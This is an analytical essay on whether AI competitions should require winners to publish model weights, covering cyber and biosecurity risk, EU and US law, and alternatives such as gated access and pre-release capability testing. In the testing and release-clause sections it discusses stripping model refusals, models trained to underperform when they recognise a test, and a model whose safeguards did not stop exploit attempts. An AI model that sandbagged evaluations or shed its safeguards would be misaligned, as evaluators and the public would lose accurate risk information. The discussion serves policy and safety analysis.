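For the systems of 2025, DARPA's rule was reasonable. Most of what the teams published was software built around language models that were already on sale. The systems produced crashes rather than finished attacks, and an ordinary fuzzer could match much of what they found. They also wrote patches, many of them good. Outsiders were slow to benefit, but the systems were probably not strong enough to give attackers a great advantage in the meantime.

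The same rule would be wrong for a system that could reliably turn obscure bugs into working attacks on widely used software. AIxCC's finalists had two weeks to publish their systems, however capable they were, but PHP's developers needed two months to patch a flaw they already knew about. If a published system found a hundred such flaws, maintainers would have no realistic chance of patching them all before attackers could exploit them.

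Zhang and colleagues defend publication partly by arguing that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. That defence weakens as the systems improve, unless repair improves at the same rate. Attackers can ignore the patching code, while maintainers still have to check each patch and persuade millions of people to install it. Before requiring publication, an organiser would have to run the winning system with the strongest language model available, not just the one the team used, and see whether it finds serious flaws in common software faster than maintainers can fix them. If it does, those maintainers need the results well before the public gets the code.

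## Who is legally responsible for a model published to win a prize?

A contest that requires publication may give the winner legal duties it would not otherwise have. Suppose a team at a German university downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on worked mathematics solutions and wins a contest run by an American organisation. To collect the prize, the team must publish the fine-tuned model under the MIT licence. Regulators or users might then assign responsibility to the company that made the base model, the team, the organiser or the platform that hosts the files.

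Contest contracts put most of the legal burden on the team. Under The Learning Agency's *Rules and Requirements*, written for an American contest in 2024, entrants promise that they have the right to license their work. They also agree to cover the host's losses if the work infringes someone's rights or breaks US or foreign law. If an entrant represents a university, the rules bind the university too, and any dispute goes to a court in Maryland. Kaggle was further removed in the Optiver contest, where, according to HeroX, it was not a party to the agreement between entrant and sponsor.

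A contract can decide who pays whom, but it can't remove a duty that the law places on someone.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The Commission enforces this part of the Act and will follow its guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do not cover liability, so other laws determine whether an injured person could sue the team.

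The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is outside the definition however much computation its training took, so the Tiny Recursive Model, which only solves grid puzzles, is excluded. The German team's model probably meets the definition, because fine-tuning on mathematics usually leaves a language model able to do many other things.

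The European Commission treats whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider, so the provider of the base model is the company that uploaded it, not the hosting platform. An organiser that merely requires publication is probably not a provider either. Its status is less clear if it publishes the winning model itself, as DARPA reserved the right to do in AIxCC, because an organisation that has a model developed and places it on the market is the provider. A contest organiser sets the task and pays for the result, but it doesn't direct the work and pays only the winners. No authority has decided whether that counts as having a model developed.

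### When research becomes publication

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exclusion covers the German team's model during training and testing. The first upload to a public repository for download in the EU normally counts as placing a model on the market, so meeting the release requirement can end the exclusion.

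The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The team could try to rely on this exclusion after publication, but an MIT licence allows companies to use the model in products, which makes it hard to argue that the model is solely for research.

The team could argue more convincingly that its release was not commercial. Under the Act, a model reaches the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A university that publishes one model and sells nothing could reasonably deny that this is commercial, though the team did publish in exchange for money. NVIDIA would find the argument much harder to make about its AIMO entry, because free models help it sell chips.

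The Commission has given academics some encouragement. When it raised the computing threshold in its draft guidelines, it explained that the smaller models among its earlier examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". That explains the choice of threshold but does not exempt universities. The guidelines do not mention prizes, and no court has ruled on the guidelines.

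### How much fine-tuning makes a new provider?

Even if the upload is commercial, the European Commission considers the team a provider only if it significantly changed the base model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A standard estimate of training computation is

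*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights.

Suppose the base model has 14 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 1.26 × 10^24 operations, so the one-third limit is 4.2 × 10^23. The team fine-tunes the model on 200,000 solutions averaging 10,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. This takes about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, or 1/2,500 of the limit. To reach the limit, the team would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

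Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. If the team cannot find or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit, which depends on whether the Act classes the base model as posing systemic risk.

| What the team knows about the base model | Limit, in operations | The team's fine-tune as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Its training computation | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1/2,500 |
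| Only that it has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1/200 |
| Only that it has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1/20,000 |

A small fine-tune is far below every limit. For a larger project, the base developer's secrecy could determine whether it exceeds the limit. Training the same model on one trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is over the fixed limit for an ordinary model but only a fifth of the limit based on the true figure.

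Computation is a poor measure of danger, however, because removing a model's refusals can take very little training yet greatly change what the model will do for a criminal. The European Commission calls its threshold "indicative", which leaves room to treat such a modification as significant. Its *General FAQ* sounds firmer and says developers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. No court has decided how to treat a tiny fine-tune that makes a model much more dangerous.

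### What open-source release excuses

The Act gives providers of open-source models lighter duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative inside it. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The German team's prize comes from the organiser, not from users, so it probably does not count as charging for the model, although the guidelines do not cover this case.

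The provider's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission keeps these duties because an open-source licence may reveal little about the training data. If the German team did become a provider, its policy and summary would have to cover only the data it used for its modification. A team that has already published its dataset, as AIMO required in 2024, would have most of what it needs for the summary.

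These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model does not test it or make it safer, so the argument for the open-source exemption, that publication already makes a model transparent, does not justify exempting such a model.

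Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, such as the Qwen2.5 base model behind NVIDIA's AIMO entry, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

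### US export rules

American export law could apply because the organiser is in the United States and receives a copy of the model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technical information need an export licence. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export.

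The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the export rules once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is enough. The regulation makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun, but not for AI models.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which many people described as a repeal. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau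 of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later.

The bureau formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, removed the export category for model weights. The German team can therefore publish without a US export licence.

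The government can still act against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Two weeks later Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

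Whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export is unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because the user never receives the model, but says that giving someone the weights probably releases technology. A similar order against an unpublished contest entry might therefore have a firmer legal basis than the one against Anthropic.

The risky period for a contest would be between the final and publication, when the organiser holds unpublished weights. Commerce could order the organiser not to send them abroad while the contest rules still required the winner to publish. The team might reply that the export rules also exclude the results of fundamental research intended for publication, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). Nobody has tested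 whether a prize entry qualifies. An order to the organiser would have little effect if the team could upload its own copy from Germany.

State laws on frontier models would not apply to the German team. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The team's base model and fine-tuning together used about 1/80 of that. The Act's heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers.

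### Barred from entering, free to download

The Learning Agency barred residents of Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and three occupied regions of Ukraine from its contest, along with anyone under US sanctions or export controls. The same rules required winners to license their work to the host under the MIT license, which allows the host to publish it worldwide. The Optiver contest excluded a similar list of countries, although its sponsor was Dutch.

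A programmer in Tehran therefore could not have entered the contest, but could download a winning system that the host put online and build a business on it. Because the rule depends on residence, an Iranian student living in Germany could join the university team unless the student was personally under sanctions.

The law treats paying a prize differently from publishing a model. Sanctions may forbid the payment because it is a transaction with a particular person, whereas publication makes the same files available to everyone. Harvard Law Review compares the export exception for published software with a limit in US sanctions law that stops the government from restricting "informational materials". That limit probably helps the team, but it is still debatable whether it covers an AI model. One company has raised the point in a lawsuit over the Anthropic order.

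The entry bans may keep organisers within the law, but they do not keep the winning system out of sanctioned countries. Blocking downloads from those countries could weaken the claim that the model is available to the public, on which the US export exception depends. The European Commission allows open-source providers to verify users for safety reasons, but not to discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A team that blocked a whole country could therefore put its exemption under the AI Act at risk.

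### When the base model's licence conflicts with the prize

The team can release its own code and data under the MIT licence, but it cannot grant rights in the base model that it doesn't have. If the base model's licence forbids commercial use, a team that publishes the complete fine-tuned model under MIT is wrongly telling companies that they may sell products based on it. A company that relied on this could face a claim from the base model's developer, and the organiser could then try to recover any losses of its own from the team.

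The Learning Agency required each entrant to warrant that it was the "sole and exclusive owner" of its submission. Under a literal reading, no team that fine-tunes someone else's model can truthfully promise this. The rules excused entrants from licensing "generally commercially available software" that they did not own and the host could obtain cheaply. A free model might fit that description, but the rules did not mention models, and the fine-tuned weights combine the original developer's work with the team's.

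The team could try to separate them by publishing only its changes to the weights. Users would download the base model under its original licence and add the changes themselves. This would make the ownership clearer, but the developer could argue that the changes derive from its model and so fall under its licence. That argument depends partly on whether copyright protects weights, which the law has not settled. Even if copyright doesn't protect them, the team may have accepted the licence as a contract when it downloaded the model.

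Safety restrictions can cause the same conflict. The European Commission accepts that an open-source licence may contain narrow, proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten public safety. A base model whose licence forbids using it for help with weapons could therefore count as open source under the AI Act. But the contest would not accept that licence, because the MIT licence it requires has no such limit, and the team could not remove the limit from the base model without the developer's permission.

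The Learning Agency's and Optiver's rules both let organisers disqualify a winner over a licence conflict or give it a week to fix the problem. A week may be enough to replace a software library but is rarely enough to rebuild a winning system on another model. A team can avoid the conflict by choosing a base model with a permissive licence at the start. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, so a team that built on it would face no conflict in a contest that requires that licence.

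## Rules between full publication and secrecy

A contest organiser can ask for less than full publication. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that the developer of a very capable model could often pursue the goals of openness by safer means than releasing the weights. These goals are outside evaluation of models, faster progress on useful research, and wider control over AI. An organiser also needs to show that the winner earned the prize.

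### Private verification

The simplest alternative is for teams to give their systems to the organiser and nobody else, as in *The FrontierOR Challenge* and the AIcrowd contest. The organiser can re-run an entry and search its code for cheating, which is usually enough to decide who won. This arrangement keeps the system away from almost everyone who might misuse it, but also from researchers who might explain or improve it. The public has to trust the organiser's result. The organiser must also protect unpublished weights from theft, which a small non-profit may do badly.

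ARC Prize avoids the theft problem when it tests commercial models for its leaderboard, because the models stay with their makers. Its policy is to send its semi-private puzzles to a company's hosted model after the company has agreed not to retain them. It still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. A run can cost up to $10,000, and ARC Prize reports a single run, so the score depends partly on chance. The testing software and settings are public, and for ARC-AGI-3 anyone can watch replays of the model's games.

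Several rules limit the companies' influence. ARC Prize accepts money from AI laboratories but discloses it, and staff with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about that company's results. If a company submits an unreleased model, ARC Prize publishes the score within 30 days of the model's release, so the company can't hide a poor result for long while selling the model. The policy sets no deadline for a model the company never releases. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

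ARC Prize requires more disclosure from smaller teams than from large companies. It tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than one test. OpenAI can therefore get a verified score for a model it keeps secret. Other teams can ask for verification only if they publish everything needed to run the system, and downloadable weights alone don't qualify. Teams that ARC Prize doesn't verify can still post results on a community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

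### Publishing the record without the weights

An organiser can also publish everything a system produced, along with the software around the model, but keep the model private. The fullest example is the third batch of tests by First Proof, a non-profit run by mathematicians that measures how well AI does research mathematics.

Mathematicians submitted problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. First Proof chose ten of them, in fields from topology to statistics. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organisers ran five systems themselves and allowed each system one attempt per problem. They tested the systems from 2 to 5 October 2026, giving each 24 hours and no human help.

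Thirty expert reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three reviewers scored each solution from −1 to 1 and marked correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Negative marks penalized bad solutions more than blanks, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a paper by a team that later reused the problems, lists the number of correct solutions for each of the five systems.

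| System | Models it used | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from an academic team | GPT-6 Astra and other closed models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean, from an academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to luck, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's. The mathematics in the solutions was better than the writing. Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for exposition.

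The open-weight result is much less likely to be due to chance. Although the run cost about $2,000, every Humanize solution contained major errors. A system able to solve a quarter of such problems would score zero only about 6% of the time. First Proof's reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind. Yet Kimi K3, running in the Humanize team's scaffold, had solved all six problems at the 2026 Olympiad, so Olympiad success is a poor predictor of research ability. First Proof plans to test open and closed systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open ones fail.

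If First Proof had required entrants to publish their weights, its best score would have been zero, and the test would not have shown that AI could solve nine of the ten problems. First Proof instead published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the reviewers' reports, the costs, the logs and the scaffolds' source code. Outsiders can use this record to dispute a grade, trace where a proof went wrong, or investigate why MerLean solved three fewer problems than a model it was built on.

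*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used the record to test its system on the same ten problems, with the answers hidden from the system. A second language model compared the results with the published answers. This check is weaker than First Proof's because a proof can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument.

Readers can see how often each system succeeded in First Proof because the organisers chose the problems in advance and published the failures too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that same month, only ten of the proofs came with the prompts. First Proof adopted its format after learning from a looser first batch, in which anyone could try the problems and share the results. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026)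 presents an internal model's attempts at that batch. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes an account in which some entries in the batch appeared to come from week-long dialogues with people, which the rules forbade. Human help is much harder to hide when organisers run the systems and publish the logs.

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-6 Astra or inspect its internal activity, even with a complete record. Expert grading is also hard to scale. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

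The record can be hazardous too. Logs from a hacking contest might contain complete attacks. Logs can also be used to train other models. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If a developer can collect such outputs through ordinary use of a model, publishing thousands of pages of the model's best work makes this easier.

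### Access for approved researchers

Researchers who want to retrain a system or probe its internal activity need more than its record. Under structured access, the organiser lets selected people study the system subject to conditions, as the AIMO Interpretability Challenge does with AIMO entries. This preserves most of the scientific value of publication, at least for those given access.

The organiser can send each group a copy of the model or host it on its own machines. Sending copies is cheaper but much riskier. If 50 groups each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A single leak has the same effect as publication, except that defenders get no warning. Hosting leaves the organiser only one copy to protect, but it has to pay for the chips.

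Critics of gated access reply that it favours insiders. Organisers find it easiest to approve people they already know at institutions they have heard of, and a researcher who needs access again next year has a reason to judge the system leniently this year. ARC Prize's revenue threshold shows how a sensible-looking criterion can unintentionally favour large companies. Organisers can reduce these problems by publishing their criteria, drawing lots among qualified applicants and giving up any right to approve what researchers write.

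Those measures make access fairer, but most people would still not have it. Structured access therefore serves Seger and colleagues' first aim, outside evaluation, much better than the aim of spreading control over AI. A small company, for example, can't build a product on a model it is only allowed to study.

### Delayed and staged release

Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare, and everyone still gets the system eventually. An organiser can also release a system in stages, for instance the scaffold first and the weights later. Developers sometimes do this voluntarily. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later.

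How long a release should be delayed depends on what people do in the meantime. PHP's developers needed about two months to patch flaws they already knew about, so twelve days would not have been enough for them. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a delay much longer than that will protect few people unless the competition entry is better than the best closed model.

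Delayed release mainly hurts other researchers. If a method comes out six months late, they may not be able to use it in the next contest, and the winner keeps a private lead in the meantime. The team might also change its mind about publishing. An organiser can prevent this by holding the files from the start and publishing them itself on the agreed date. DARPA reserved a similar power over AIxCC systems.

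### Testing before release

A delay treats harmless and dangerous systems alike. A capability test tries to tell them apart, so that only the dangerous ones stay private.

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. According to the news site TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models.

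One part of the test used 41 tasks based on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, which made their overall estimate less certain.

Moonshot was free to ignore the result, and it released the weights soon afterwards. A contest rule could make such a test binding and give the testers the weights so they can run every test. They would need to remove the model's refusals and train it for the harmful task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

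Private companies can also do this testing. Irregular tested the same model in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found it considerably more reliable than earlier open-weight models over long hacking sessions. Irregular also notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one benchmark of this kind, CyScenarioBench. A test on which every system scores zero can't show which is more dangerous, and a year-long contest may need a new test before it ends.

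A capability test allows full publication of every entry that passes. Its main danger is false reassurance, since a capable model can score badly because the testers gave it poor software or too little time. It also requires money and expert attention that a small contest may not have.

### Removing hazardous training material

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering its training data. If this works, publishing the model can't reveal that information. Further training can easily undo a model's refusals, but anyone who wants to add the missing information has to get it from somewhere else.

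In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with ordinary data and some with filtered data. The filter first looked for terms common in papers on hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, a model that judged whether each was about a dangerous topic. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

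Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on biothreat-related text. The models resisted for 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Existing safeguards of that kind usually fail within a few hundred steps.

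These results have limits. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a search engine could restore some of the dangerous capability. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and a more patient attacker could use more. The models were small, and the researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless subjects related to biological threats, which are weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon.

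Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security material from the data used in the middle of training and security exercises from the reinforcement learning that followed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test of the effect, in which the model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The released version succeeded on 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this filtering.

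The failure rate doubled, but that will barely hinder an attacker who can choose among targets. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Filtering probably worked less well here than in biology because finding flaws in code takes much the same skill as writing or repairing code, and Moonshot kept the ordinary coding data. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, so the new model inherited whatever K3 had learned.

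Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, a more modest aim than making its model harmless. By its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore moved Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1 Flash's to below it. But on longer attacks against simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match the closed frontier of June 2026, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A developer that relies on one test can miss an advance that shows up on another.

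Most contest teams can't use the stronger method because they start from a model that someone else has trained, so they can filter only the material they add. An organiser that wants thorough filtering has to restrict which base models teams may use. AIMO did this for a different reason when it limited one contest to fully open models.

### A conditional release clause

An organiser could combine these methods in a rule that requires publication unless a test finds a specific danger. The rule might work like this:

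1. Each winner gives the organiser its complete system, including the weights, code, data and training recipe, before the organiser awards the prize.
2. An outside tester, chosen before the contest opens, removes any refusals and gives the system the best models and software that an attacker could get. The tester compares it with systems that are already public, leaving out earlier winners of the same contest.
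3. If the danger stays below a limit announced in advance, the team publishes everything within 30 days.
4. If the danger exceeds the limit, the organiser withholds only the parts responsible. It publishes the rest, along with the scores and whatever logs the tester considers safe.
5. Approved researchers can study the withheld parts on the organiser's machines. The tester repeats the test every six months, and the organiser publishes those parts once they fall below the limit.
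6. The team gets the full prize either way. Only the tester can invoke the exception, and the team can't sell or license the withheld parts while it lasts.

The second rule doesn't count earlier winners as public, because otherwise a contest could raise its own limit year after year by publishing slightly more dangerous systems. As a result, the organiser will sometimes withhold a system no more dangerous than last year's winner, which protects hardly anyone. An organiser that finds this wasteful could count earlier winners, but would then need another way to watch for gradual drift.

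Teams should get the full prize because a penalty would encourage them to hide dangerous abilities, for example by training the system to do badly when it recognises the test. But full payment also tempts teams to fail the test on purpose so that they can avoid publishing. Suppose the prize is $100,000 and a team could earn $60,000 from its method if nobody else had it. The team gets $100,000 if it publishes, but $160,000 if it fails on purpose and can still sell the method. Even if $30,000 of the prize were withheld, failing would earn the team $130,000, which is still more than it would get by publishing.

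The ban on sales removes most of that gain, but not all of it, because a company could quietly use the same method in another product and the organiser would struggle to prove it. The fourth rule helps because it requires the team to publish everything that isn't dangerous, which will often include the method it wanted to keep to itself.

The limit also has to allow for chance. Suppose the test has 41 tasks, and the entry and the best public system both solve 30% of such tasks. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A limit of a 20-point lead would wrongly stop about one harmless entry in forty, and would let through about five in six entries that are truly 10 points better than anything public. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 3 points, so the organiser can set a much lower limit without stopping many harmless entries.

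The clause would work quite differently in three kinds of contest.

| Contest | Tester | Result that stops full publication | What the public still gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | A private security evaluator | The entry clearly beats its base model and other public models at long hacking tasks | Solutions, mathematical data and the recipe for using them |
| Vulnerability discovery | A government AI security institute | The system finds serious flaws in common software faster than maintainers can fix them | Scores, patches and a general account of the method |
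| Protein design | Biosecurity specialists with a laboratory | The system is clearly better than public tools at designing harmless stand-ins for toxins | Designs for the contest's own targets and the laboratory results |

#### Olympiad mathematics

Almost every Olympiad entry should pass a safety test. Public models can already win gold, so the tester only needs to check for side effects, such as whether training on long proofs has made the model more persistent at hacking. A private evaluator could compare the entry with its base model and publish a short report, and the organiser could pay the prize as usual.

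A team that wanted to keep its recipe secret could add hacking exercises to its training data so that its model failed the test. But the team has to hand over its data, so the tester would see the exercises. The organiser could then publish the recipe and the mathematical data but withhold the exercises and the finished weights. Outsiders could train a version without the hacking skills, and the team would gain nothing by cheating. The organiser could also refuse to pay if it concluded that the team had done this deliberately, provided the rules had warned entrants.

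The test would need to change if the contest moved to research mathematics, where open models are far behind and a winner's results could be dangerous. Because Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography, the testers would have to include cryptographers.

#### Vulnerability discovery

In a contest like AIxCC, the ability that wins the prize is also what makes a system dangerous, so many strong entries might fail the test. A government institute is a better tester because it can warn the makers of affected software and has experience handling secret information. It would run the system on current versions of widely used programs and report every serious flaw to the maintainers.

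Suppose the system finds 60 serious flaws in a month and the maintainers can fix ten a month. They need six months to clear the list, so the organiser pays the prize immediately, gives the maintainers early access to the system, and withholds it from everyone else until the list is clear. With a newer language model, the same system might find another 90 flaws at the next test. If the maintainers still fix only ten a month, the list will keep growing and the organiser may never publish the system.

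That outcome would suit a company that sells a flaw-finding service. The company wouldn't have to cheat to get it, because a good enough system would fail the test anyway. Under the sixth rule, however, the company couldn't sell the system while the organiser withheld it, so companies with a product to protect would probably not enter. An organiser that wants them to enter could allow sales to software maintainers and hospitals, but the winner would then have a reason to hope that the exception lasts.

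#### Protein design

A protein-design contest might call for software that designs proteins to attach to a target, such as a molecule on a tumour cell. The same software might help someone improve a toxin. The tester would use the entry and the public tools to design harmless proteins that pose similar technical problems, and a laboratory would make and measure both sets. This would be slower and more expensive than a hacking test, but computer predictions alone could be wrong about which designs work.

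The winner of such a contest is likely to be better than public tools at designing many kinds of protein. If the tester counted any general improvement as a danger, the organiser could never publish a good entry. The test therefore has to measure performance on hazardous kinds of protein separately. An entry that was much better at tumour targets but no better at the stand-ins for toxins would pass.

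Filtering toxins and dangerous viruses out of the training data could help teams build entries like that. O'Brien and colleagues got encouraging results with filtering, but they tested language models trained on ordinary text. A protein model might recover the missing ability from far fewer examples, and an attacker could find many toxin sequences in public databases, so the tester would have to retrain the entry on such sequences before deciding that it was safe.

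Mistakes matter more here than in the other two contests because there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people against a new toxin. The organiser should therefore withhold the weights when the laboratory results are unclear, and still pay the prize. It should also say little about why an entry failed, since misusers would learn what to look for from a detailed explanation. This secrecy makes the exception easy to exploit. A drug company whose method is worth far more than the prize could include toxins in its training data, fail the test and keep the method secret, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The organiser can prevent the easiest version of this by banning toxin data from the start and disqualifying any team that uses it.
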